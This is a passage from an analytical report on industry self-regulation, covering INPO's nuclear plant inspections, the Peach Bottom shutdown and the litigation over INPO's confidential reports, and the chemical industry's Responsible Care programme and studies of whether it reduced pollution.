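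In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, and an inflation adjustment later raised it to $75.5 million, according to a notice in the NRC's online library (2024). By July 2025 it was about $158 million, roughly seven times the 1979 figure after inflation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists 95 reactors in the pool, for a combined limit of about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the limit to $165.9 million per reactor, and with the first layer of insurance the total comes to about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

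In the ten-firm model, the Act turned part of S, the harm that one firm's accident does to the others, into a debt. But the Act probably played only a small part in the founding of INPO, because utilities had more to fear from losing public consent than from this debt. The first layer of insurance provided $140 million for Three Mile Island, and insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so no other owner received a bill. The $5 million per reactor was also a modest sum for a utility. A few years later, Philadelphia Electric was spending about that much every month on replacement electricity for one closed plant.

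Utilities could also pay for safety more easily than most companies could. In 1979 a utility generally sold electricity in its own territory at prices that a state commission approved, so it could often recover the cost of longer training from its customers. The Kemeny Commission worried that state commissions might disallow such costs or delay their recovery, and asked the state commissions to consider safety when setting rates.

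### How an inspection works

INPO is a nonprofit organisation in Atlanta, and utilities fund it in proportion to the number of reactors they own. Its president answers to a board of senior utility executives, most of them chief executives. INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*.

*Changing Business as Usual* gives a detailed public account of the method as it stood in 2010. Papers from the 1980s describe many of the same steps. In 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It matched the industry's salaries, which a government agency could not do, so it could hire people who knew as much as the people they inspected. About 60 of its employees were on long-term loan from member utilities.

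An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, and another third were engineers whom utilities had lent for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peer evaluators, utility employees who joined for a single inspection and could not work for the company being inspected. They took any better practices they had seen back to their own plants.

The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent, then two weeks on site. It watched people work, including crews handling simulated emergencies, and tried to see a start-up or shutdown if one was due. It looked at maintenance and engineering, workers' exposure to radiation, and how the plant found and corrected its mistakes. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. In 1991 INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months, and by 2010 the interval was two years.

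INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its reports were not checklists. In 1985, for example, the inspectors began their notes on Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with the objective that managers should monitor the station's work in order to improve it. They found that managers and supervisors were not involved enough in watching and coaching staff from day to day, and cited a related finding from the year before. They recommended that managers observe operations and maintenance often, and check that corrective action was complete.

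The team presented its results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gave the plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president met the chief executives of all the member utilities in a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Others with low grades usually described how they were trying to improve. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, recognition that a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

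After the inspection, the plant wrote down what it would do about each problem. INPO gave more attention to plants with poor grades, and might send a small team to check progress or arrange for another utility to lend staff. It also inspected and accredited each utility's training programmes, and by 2010 it did so every two years. This responded directly to the Kemeny Commission's complaint about shallow training.

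INPO's system for sharing incident reports addressed the failure to share lessons after Davis-Besse. INPO staff collected reports of events at every plant, picked out those that could happen elsewhere and sent an analysis to all members. In 1989, for example, a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a jumper cable across the wrong equipment while trying to clear an electrical fault. Two pumps lost power and the operators had to shut the reactor down. Other utilities learned of the incident from INPO within months.

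### Peers, insurer and regulator

INPO cannot fine a utility or revoke its licence. It relies on pressure from three directions: other chief executives, an insurer and the NRC.

The chief executives have reason to care about one another's plants. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," said Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. He said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal units. Morris attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives. They were required to attend the meeting on grades, where an executive whose plant had done badly faced people who understood his excuses and could suffer if it had an accident. Rees regarded this as regulation by a community, which worked through a shared industrial morality as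 well as pressure. INPO's inspectors constantly told people what it meant to do their particular jobs responsibly, so anyone who broke a rule had also failed in their role.

The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the utilities own. It covers damage to a plant and the cost of replacing its power, and it charges less for sites with good INPO grades. *Changing Business as Usual* calls the incentive tremendous but gives no figures for the discounts. NEIL also requires its policyholders to be active members of INPO. If a utility left INPO, NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending its cover, and the utility would have to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. By 2010 none had tried.

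The NRC makes this threat more serious by requiring owners to carry insurance for the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. It introduced the requirement after Three Mile Island, and the minimum is now at least $1.06 billion for each site. NRC staff write that only NEIL currently sells this insurance, so a utility cannot easily leave INPO without losing cover that it needs in order to operate. The industry thereby dealt with a weakness of most associations, whose members can simply quit. The link may have been looser in the 1980s, when several other insurers also served the industry.

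The NRC has the legal powers that INPO lacks, and it keeps its own inspectors at every plant. By 2010 INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them if it found serious problems at a plant. An executive who ignored INPO had to expect the NRC to find the same problems and order him to fix them.

The NRC risked relying too much on INPO. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined this risk for members of Congress in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the NRC had done something close to that in 1982. Teams of experienced NRC inspectors had been visiting plants to assess how well they were managed, including ten plants in 1981. NRC staff who went along on INPO's early evaluations thought them similar but more comprehensive,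 so the agency cut its own inspections to between three and six a year.

Those management inspections depended heavily on judging how people ran a plant, a weakness that more visits might not have cured. NRC inspectors assessed Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984. The next year, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied water to its steam generators. NRC staff had recommended an extra pump in 1979, but the agency had given the utility time to study alternatives. After the 1985 failure, the NRC replaced its management inspections with detailed examinations of safety equipment. INPO's evaluations also covered engineering and maintenance, but they relied heavily on the same kind of judgment.

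### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom, downstream of Three Mile Island on the Susquehanna, and owned them jointly with three other utilities. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a letter to the company's board, with many of INPO's earlier warnings attached. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

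INPO's fourth evaluation, in December 1984, found that performance was declining. Supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and plant managers expected their superiors to overturn any strong action they took. The inspectors noted that many of the problems were old. INPO had criticised the plant's control of its drawings and procedures as early as 1980, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. In 1987 inspectors checked 23 drawings in one of the plant's control rooms and found 22 out of date, some by as many as 15 revisions.

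INPO came back earlier than usual, in December 1985. It found 431 shortcomings, 141 of which involved staff performance. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. Management was so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that Pate wrote to Everett again, warning that nothing would improve until Everett himself acknowledged the need for change and told his organisation so.

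In March 1986 operators made errors with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar events had already occurred at other plants, and Pate met Everett and Austin privately to complain that the company had not trained its operators on those events. INPO could not make a company use the warnings it sent to every plant.

The NRC was also dissatisfied. In June 1986 it issued an assessment that criticised management's involvement and defensive attitude, and it fined the company $200,000, double the original amount because of its record. The agency's senior official asked Everett to come to Washington, and in November the NRC's chairman met him privately. INPO had inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement and improved its grade to 4.

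Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them and, according to one account, barred an engineer from the area around the controls. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' conduct, without success, and then told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on shift.

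In May, after an investigation, the company reported allegations that almost every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses also described video games, fights with rubber bands and paper balls, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. A worker in another control room had slept on a table under a coat.

At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. But in August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Its executives insisted that the trouble was confined to Peach Bottom, and pointed to the good results at Limerick, their newer plant. Pate argued that utilities usually gave a new plant their best people, so Limerick's success did not show that headquarters was sound. He briefed a committee of the board on 28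 August 1987. This is the first contact with the directors listed in his chronology, and it came more than two and a half years after the December 1984 evaluation.

In September INPO lowered the grade to 5 again. At the exit meeting in October Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December Austin resisted showing INPO the file from the company's investigation, but gave way when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The file was about seven inches thick and contained no analysis. It described misconduct that was more widespread or more serious than the company had told INPO or the panel.

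Pate sent his letter to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he held headquarters responsible. Shift supervisors, operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs or faced other measures, while nobody in the corporate organisation seemed to have been held accountable. The managers who had failed for years held the key posts in the new structure, and Pate thought that hiring one outsider to lead them would not be enough. He asked Everett to give copies of the letter to every director, NEIL and the plant's other owners, and to let the NRC's senior officials read one.

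Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January. In a covering note he wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility, but that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and Everett retired in April.

The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The other owners sued Philadelphia Electric. The first reactor restarted in April 1989, and the NRC lifted its order in October. The press estimated that the shutdown cost between $250 million and $300 million, including $168 million for replacement electricity.

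### Why years of warnings failed

After Peach Bottom, people in the industry knew that INPO had "a great deal of clout", as *Changing Business as Usual* puts it. The same chapter credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter does not support that. In his account, the NRC acted after General Electric engineers reported that operators were sleeping. INPO had inspected the plant five months earlier and raised its grade. Operators can behave well for two weeks when they know inspectors are coming, but it is much harder to do so for months in front of engineers who work the same shifts.

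Peach Bottom received a 5, the lowest grade, in 1986 and ran for another fourteen months. By 2010 a 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown.

INPO's warnings went mainly to Everett and Austin, and by its own analysis the problem began at the top of the company. Two executives who did not accept the criticism could therefore keep it from having any effect. The other sources of pressure seem to have done little. The insurer, NEIL, had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluations of the company's reactors, so it could have known about the first 5. Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL or other chief executives before the shutdown. They may have acted without his recording it, but if so it was not enough.

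Ignoring INPO also cost the company little while the plant ran. The $200,000 fine was less than the company later spent on two days of replacement electricity. Once the reactors stopped, every month of delay was expensive and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO's opinion of its managers then mattered much more, because the NRC was unlikely to trust a recovery plan that the industry's own experts had condemned.

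INPO's contribution is harder to identify, because the NRC had also criticised the company's management and in September 1987 had refused to accept that the problems were confined to the plant. But INPO bypassed the executives and went to the directors. It could show them several years of private warnings, and it told them that the executives were unlikely to fix the problems. The directors could not easily dismiss this criticism as the work of officials who did not understand the business, because the company helped to pay for INPO, whose inspectors included engineers from other utilities. Everett and Austin left soon after the letter, but by then the plant had been closed for ten months. INPO would probably have had much less influence over a plant that was still running.

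Pate also disagreed with the company, and perhaps with some NRC officials, about the remedy. The recovery plans included quality inspectors on every shift, a larger review board and several other groups to watch the managers. Pate thought some of this necessary but warned that so many monitors would weaken the managers who were supposed to be accountable. His example was the General Electric engineers, whose presence had probably made the operators behave worse. The example was awkward, because without those engineers the NRC might not have learned what was going on.

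### Secrecy and the courts

INPO shows its grades to utility executives, site managers and NEIL, but does not publish them. Its officials told GAO that making its reports public would make employees less open with inspectors and utilities less willing to cooperate. They said a company that had to defend itself in public would aim only to meet the legal requirements. INPO measured plants against a standard of excellence, so even a plant that obeyed every regulation could look bad in its reports. The officials also said publication would make INPO seem like a second regulator.

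These arguments are reasonable, because no sanction works on a problem that employees have hidden from the inspectors. But Peach Bottom is partly evidence against them. Three years of confidential criticism had not led Austin to resign. He resigned after a letter that Pate had marked private and confidential became public.

Secrecy also means outsiders have to take INPO's rigour on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, has at times accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Even a state government had trouble getting information. In September 1988, after months of failed persuasion, Pennsylvania ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand over files about Peach Bottom. The company appealed, and the two sides did not agree on access until the following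 February.

Some information never reached the public because INPO had already sent it to the industry. The NRC was publishing about 90 notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems. Over two years it dropped about 12, including one on leaking relief valves at three plants, because NRC staff saw no point in duplicating warnings that the utilities had already received from INPO. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

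In August 1982 the NRC (1982) told the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project that the agency held some of INPO's event reports under an agreement with INPO. Critical Mass requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act in 1984. The NRC refused because the Act exempts confidential commercial information, and the group sued.

Under a 1974 precedent, such information counted as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain similar information, or seriously harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it. The NRC had the power to demand the reports from the utilities, so it was hard to argue that publication would stop the agency from getting them. A district judge ruled for the NRC in 1986 and again in 1990, and each time a panel of appeal judges sent the case back. In 1991 the panel asked for testimony from working-level employees on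 whether secrecy affected their willingness to talk to INPO, which would have directly tested INPO's main argument.

The full D.C. Circuit took the case over before anyone could give that testimony. In August 1992 it ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The majority kept the old test for information that companies have to supply, but held that information they supply voluntarily is confidential if they don't customarily release that kind of information to the public. INPO did not release its event reports, so they stayed secret.

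Critical Mass objected that agencies and industries could use this rule to hide information by agreeing that companies would volunteer what the agency could have demanded. It alleged that the NRC had done this by dropping a plan for much wider compulsory reporting when INPO took on a voluntary system. Judge James Buckley replied for the majority that the Act did not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, argued in dissent that a company could now make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would examine whether the custom was reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 1993.

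The ruling concerned only INPO's analyses of events. Utilities still had to report the events themselves to the NRC, which published those reports. The case did not cover the plants' grades and evaluations, but the public had no way to check those either, so it depended on the NRC to read them. Until August 1990, the NRC largely let its inspectors at each plant decide which evaluations to review. It then required them to read every one, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing some of INPO's reports on it. The inspectors still could not keep copies or base regulatory action on what they read. When GAO asked NRC staff for an example of using an INPO evaluation in their oversight of the industry, they could not give one.

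## Chemical makers adopt a code without penalties, 1984 to 2000

On 3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent tens of tons of gas over the city. Union Carbide put the deaths at about 2,000 and the Indian government at more than 5,000, according to Partridge's *Corporate Self-Regulation*.

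Chemical companies were already unpopular. In 1976 an accident at a plant in Seveso, Italy, had spread dioxin over the surrounding countryside, and in 1978 toxic waste was found beneath a housing development at Love Canal in New York State. In polls cited by King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994) reports that by 1990 only the tobacco industry ranked lower. Chemical makers worried less about consumer boycotts than about stricter laws and neighbours who would fight every new plant.

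In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. From 1987 the law required manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees to report their releases of any listed chemical they handled in large amounts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory, so anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, whereas INPO kept its grades of nuclear plants secret. In the early 1990s chemical companies accounted for 44 percent of the releases reported nationally, about three times as much as the next industry.

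### Canada writes the code

In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by the image of the whole industry, so most Canadians would not notice if Dow ran its own plants well. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the Canadian programme to this kind of discovery.

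In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, whose members had more than 90 percent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of principles on Responsible Care. A dozen members signed it in 1983, but others held back because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as the standard of proper care after an accident. Members also wondered whether a joint code might break competition law. The association twice asked the federal Competition Bureau, which gave a favourable opinion both times. In 1984, after Bhopal and a poll that showed wide distrust, the association made the statement a condition of membership.

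Experts from member companies then turned the principles into six codes with 152 requirements, covering areas from research to hazardous waste. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed the drafts, and each code went through six or seven versions. New members had three years to comply. The association doubled its fees to pay for the work, and large companies taught smaller ones how to control emissions.

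Chief executives met every quarter in six regional groups to compare their progress. Brian Wastle, who ran the programme for the association, thought few could bear to admit failure in front of their peers. By 1994 the association reported that established members had met 98 percent of the requirements, but its only evidence was what the companies themselves had told it. Critics, some of them on the advisory panel, pressed for an independent check.

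From 1994 every company had to host a verification team of industry experts, a representative of the advisory panel and a local resident. The team read documents, toured the site and interviewed managers, suppliers, customers and neighbours. It focused more on whether the company had sound procedures than on whether pollution had fallen. Moffet and colleagues also point out that its members were not licensed auditors and some of their criteria were vague.

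According to Wastle, only two companies left the association over Responsible Care. The association asked one to leave for refusing to do the required public outreach, and the other disagreed with the programme's advertising. The association did not automatically expel members that broke the law. Tioxide was a member when it received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws, in a case that drew wide publicity in 1995. The association's officials admitted that keeping offenders damaged the programme's credibility. But expelling them would have ended the association's influence over companies whose accidents could still hurt everyone else.

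### The American version

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) launched its own Responsible Care programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association's roughly 180 member companies made most of the industry's output. Companies had to adopt the programme to keep their membership and the lobbying and other services that came with it.

Each participating company's chief executive committed it to ten guiding principles, which included responding to local communities' concerns, giving priority to safety when planning new products, promptly reporting hazards and helping other companies do the same. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices. Four of the codes covered emergency planning with the community, pollution prevention, chemical process safety and employee health. The other two covered products after they left the plant, during transport and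 distribution and once they reached customers.

The codes specified what companies should organise but set no level of performance. The pollution prevention code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year a company graded its own progress and sent the CMA the results, signed by its chief executive. The association told members they could move at their own pace as long as they reported continued progress. Its public slogan was "Don't trust us, track us", but the public would have had difficulty tracking companies. Robert Kennedy, Union Carbide's chief executive, conceded in 1992 that companies' voluntary reports used different formats, periods and definitions. He wanted a uniform system that outsiders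 could verify plant by plant, much as auditors check a balance sheet.

### What happened to a company that did nothing

Very little happened in the first seven years. According to Nash, the programme had no deadline until 1996, and only a consultant who added up the returns knew how each company was doing. The CMA's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but its board could hardly enforce this without knowing which companies those were.

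The CMA considered embarrassment its most effective tool, and its thousands of meetings a year gave executives many chances to use it. But a company that was behind could decide how much to tell the others, whereas INPO's president read out every site's grade at its annual meeting.

In 1996 the board set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for members to adopt all the practices. It also began reporting the slowest companies to its Responsible Care committee, and board members and staff urged those companies to do more. Some reportedly resigned their membership under this pressure, but the association maintains that it expelled nobody. In 1998 a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and to circulate the ranking among them.

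The CMA and the Canadian association both began verification visits in 1994, but the CMA let companies refuse them. A contractor assembled a team of industry managers and outsiders, including at least one person from the local community. The team confirmed, for example, that a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but did not test whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and chose who saw it. The American and Canadian teams had similar members and overlooked similar things, so the main difference was that Canadian companies could not refuse a visit. By July 2000 about half of the CMA's members had gone through one, and companies with something to hide had an obvious reason to refuse.

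### King and Lenox test the programme

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to test whether members cut their pollution faster than non-members, as believers in peer pressure expected, or more slowly, as sceptics expected. The study followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were about a tenth of the companies but owned roughly a third of the plants.

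A simple count of pounds released would have treated chlorine gas like food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity:

E = Σ w × e

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that a plant released in a year, and w is 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that the law treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

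Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and makers of synthetic fibres emit more than makers of industrial gases. So for each sector and each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with s employees would normally emit:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this prediction, measured in standard deviations. A positive score meant that the plant emitted more than predicted for its size and sector. If a plant's emissions held steady while its competitors cut theirs, its score got worse. Each company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

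Members in 1990 tended to be large companies that specialised in chemicals. They were also better known, as King and Lenox found by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. This fits the idea that companies with the most reputation to lose will support a common scheme even if others do not contribute. But members also tended to work in dirtier sectors and to be dirtier than their competitors in them.

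The last result looks like adverse selection, but many members had joined the CMA before it had a code that could improve their reputation. The association dates back to 1872, and companies that belonged to it in 1989 had to adopt the code or leave. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence because they knew membership came with the code, and they too were dirtier than the companies that stayed out. Even this does not prove bad faith, since a dirty company also has the most to learn from its peers. Its conduct after joining is better evidence of its intentions.

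### Members fell behind

Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. The gap was 0.045 standard deviations a year when King and Lenox compared companies, and 0.021 when they compared plants. Both gaps were statistically significant.

Joining was not random, so members may have differed from other companies in ways King and Lenox did not measure. They therefore ran a second analysis that compared each company or plant only with itself over time. Members still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer significant. This estimate depended entirely on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox say there is weak evidence that members improved more slowly, but they are more confident that the programme did not make members improve faster.

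They also compared the years before and after the programme began, using total emissions instead of scores. This test could include every company that already belonged to the CMA in the late 1980s. Before 1990, members and non-members had cut their emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards, non-members' cuts sped up considerably, and members' cuts sped up less. The table shows how much the yearly rate of cuts changed, in percentage points, calculated from the study's estimates.

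| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Each company with itself | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Between plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Each plant with itself | +19.3 | +10.7 |

The gap is significant in all four rows. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before the programme, which fits the first two rows. In the plant comparisons, members did speed up, but by less than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme may have played no part in.

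King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning the attention of regulators and campaigners towards companies outside it. If so, members got the cover that critics had predicted. A small company could free ride by staying outside, and a member could do so by signing the code but skipping the expensive parts. In the ten-firm model, such a member faced a chance of detection and a penalty that were both close to zero, so the model predicts that it would cheat.

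The study used emissions that companies reported themselves, so members may have looked dirtier because they counted more carefully. It also measured size by number of employees, so members may have looked dirty for their size if they used fewer workers to make the same amount of product. If either error made members look too dirty in 1990, they might have had fewer easy cuts left, which could explain their slower progress. Comparing each company with itself removes such errors only if they stayed the same over time.

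The models also accounted for only 2 to 7 percent of the variation in improvement. Emissions often drop sharply when a plant installs new equipment and then barely change for years, so timing may explain much of the variation. The data covered only toxic releases, so they did not reflect a company's emergency preparations or improvements to the safety of its lorries.

### Distributors expel members

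Companies that bought, stored and resold chemicals had their own trade body, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, which introduced a code in 1991. It soon suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for self-assessments, though all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits of members, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing.

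| Association | Checks on members by 2000 | Members removed |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian chemical makers | Compulsory visits by teams that included outsiders | One, asked to leave |
| American chemical makers | Optional visits, which about half had received | None, by the association's account |
| American chemical distributors | Compulsory audits by an outside contractor every three years | Three in 1995 and nine after the 1998 vote |

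The distributors were stricter because their suppliers gave them a commercial reason to be. Responsible Care required chemical makers to examine the safety practices of the companies that handled their products, so a distributor might have to satisfy a different inspector for every supplier. A single audit that all suppliers trusted would save the distributor trouble and help it keep the suppliers' business. In the model's terms, r had changed sign, since a company now gained customers by taking precautions and risked losing them if it refused.

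The threat of expulsion also made it harder for bad performers to hide in the distributors' association. A distributor unwilling to undergo an audit had to give up its membership and the benefit of the association's reputation. Chemical makers faced no such choice because their association's visits were optional. But neither association named the companies that left or were expelled, so the public learned little from their departure. Nash also cautions that nobody had yet studied whether the distributors' stronger enforcement led to better environmental results. Auditors could confirm that a distributor had written instructions for unloading a truck, but they did not have to watch anyone unload one. Eighteen chemical makers paid for an additional inspection that did examine such practices.

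Nash thinks codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. These companies can stop doing business with a partner that fails to comply, whereas an association that expels a member loses that member's dues. This leaves open who would enforce a code on the large companies themselves.

### Changes that emissions did not show

Defenders of Responsible Care argued that it had to change how managers thought before it could change how much their plants emitted. Rees, who had studied INPO, and other scholars trusted regular meetings between companies to bring about this change. They had some grounds for patience, because King and Lenox's data end in 1996, when the CMA first set a deadline, which was still three years away.

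Researchers who visited 16 medium-sized members in 1995 did find changes that the emissions figures would not have shown. Nash reports that all 16 had begun to audit the companies that transported their chemicals and now demanded much more of their distributors. A few had dropped distributors that failed to meet the standard. Almost all had involved more of their employees in relations with the local community. Results inside the plants varied. Some companies merely documented what they already did, or used the programme to advertise it. Others gave the programme money and senior managers' attention, but these companies were often already committed to environmental protection.

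So the programme seems to have changed how companies dealt with outsiders more reliably than how they ran their own plants. In a 1995 CMA survey, 35 percent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. But government reporting rules and legal limits on some chemicals also contributed, and the association covered so much of the industry that few similar companies remained outside it for comparison. Moffet and colleagues found wide agreement, including among people outside the industry, that the programme had at least ensured that all members cut their emissions, not just a few leaders. That is plausible, since the Canadian association had more ways to put pressure on members that lagged behind. However, King and Lenox's results show why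 falling emissions among members are not enough to establish that the programme was responsible.

Gunningham gave a reason why checks might help even if no company wants to cheat. Managers may be willing to do their share but fear that competitors will not do theirs, which he called an assurance problem. A visit from outsiders can reassure them in a way that a competitor's own report cannot. He doubted that the programme, as it then stood, could provide this reassurance. In Australia, where he did most of his research, the association of smaller specialty manufacturers had withdrawn completely, complaining of the cost and fearing that the code on the public's right to information would expose trade secrets.

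### A critic on the advisory panel

The CMA had set up a Public Advisory Panel in 1989. Ernest Partridge, a philosopher who supports strong government regulation, joined it in 1994 and stayed for seven years. The other members included scientists, engineers, environmental activists and community leaders. The association chose them, picked most of the topics and speakers, and gave them no research budget. Professional facilitators ran the meetings, and Partridge considered their integrity beyond reproach.

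Partridge was impressed by much of what he saw. He visited about twenty large plants and could not recall the pervasive smell he had expected at any of them. At two, the waste water was clean enough to feed wetlands that the companies had set aside for wildlife. He believed the figures showing fewer accidents and releases, and thought that many plant managers cared more about the programme than the association's own officials did. However, the panel went where its hosts took it, so it probably saw their better plants.

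The panel's main complaint was about lobbying, which it raised every year in its letter for the association's annual report. Its members had heard that the CMA and company officials had practically written a revision of the Clean Water Act in private meetings with Republican leaders after the 1994 elections. The panel had no power over what the association did.

After 1996 the panel met less often and for fewer days, and officials increasingly told it about decisions they had already made. Partridge thought that the programme's founding executives were retiring and that their successors cared more about profit and politics. In 2000 the association renamed itself the American Chemistry Council, and the panel objected that the new name sounded like that of a scholarly society. That December the association told panel members by telephone that it was abolishing the panel.

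The call came days after the Supreme Court settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. Partridge suspects that the association no longer needed the panel once it expected a friendly government, but admits this is speculation. The meetings had already been shrinking for years under a Democratic president. Partridge left convinced that self-regulation could bring real but partial gains, and that the public still needed government regulation. The association's president told him he was disappointed that seven years had not changed his mind.

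### What the industry gained

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents at one American chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the companies had set up their self-regulatory programme. The programme may therefore have given companies much of the protection they wanted, even though members' emissions were falling no faster than those of non-members.

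The two findings are compatible, because a plant can become less likely to explode without releasing fewer toxic chemicals in a normal year. Investors may also have expected the programme to hold off stricter laws, whatever it did for safety. King and Lenox had already explained how an industry's reputation could recover without a fall in pollution. Overfishing harms a fishing community whether or not anyone else hears about it, but pollution harmed the chemical companies' shared reputation only if people noticed. Their association could therefore protect members by improving public perception instead of reducing pollution.

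The general public was harder to persuade than investors. A survey for the Canadian association in 1999 found that people valued the industry's products and jobs but thought it did no better than a fair job of limiting risks to health and the environment. Communities near the plants were friendlier, and so were governments. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian officials became more willing to accept voluntary commitments in place of rules, for example on benzene emissions. The association also cited Responsible Care when it argued against regulation, and its members lobbied against stronger powers in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. This worried critics who otherwise approved of the programme, because the threat of government action had helped to create it and the association was using the programme's success to weaken that threat.

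In the ten-firm model, a programme that reassures investors lowers S, the harm that one company's accident does to the others. This benefits every company, but it also gives each one less reason to care how the others behave. King drew a similar lesson in *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* (Tuck School of Business), arguing that self-regulation will fulfil its potential only if outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he wrote that his research with Lenox helped to change Responsible Care, which later adopted outside certification.

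## Responsible Care after outside certification, 2002 to 2026

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) estimates that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in Responsible Care's original codes in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. A company that had adopted every practice had nothing left to achieve under the programme, and some members had begun to distance themselves from it.

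The American Chemistry Council, formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association, rebuilt the programme in stages. In 2002 it adopted a security code and approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. In 2003 it introduced the Responsible Care Management System, a set of procedures that members had to follow in their health, safety, security and environmental work. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. The council also required them to publish environmental figures on its website.

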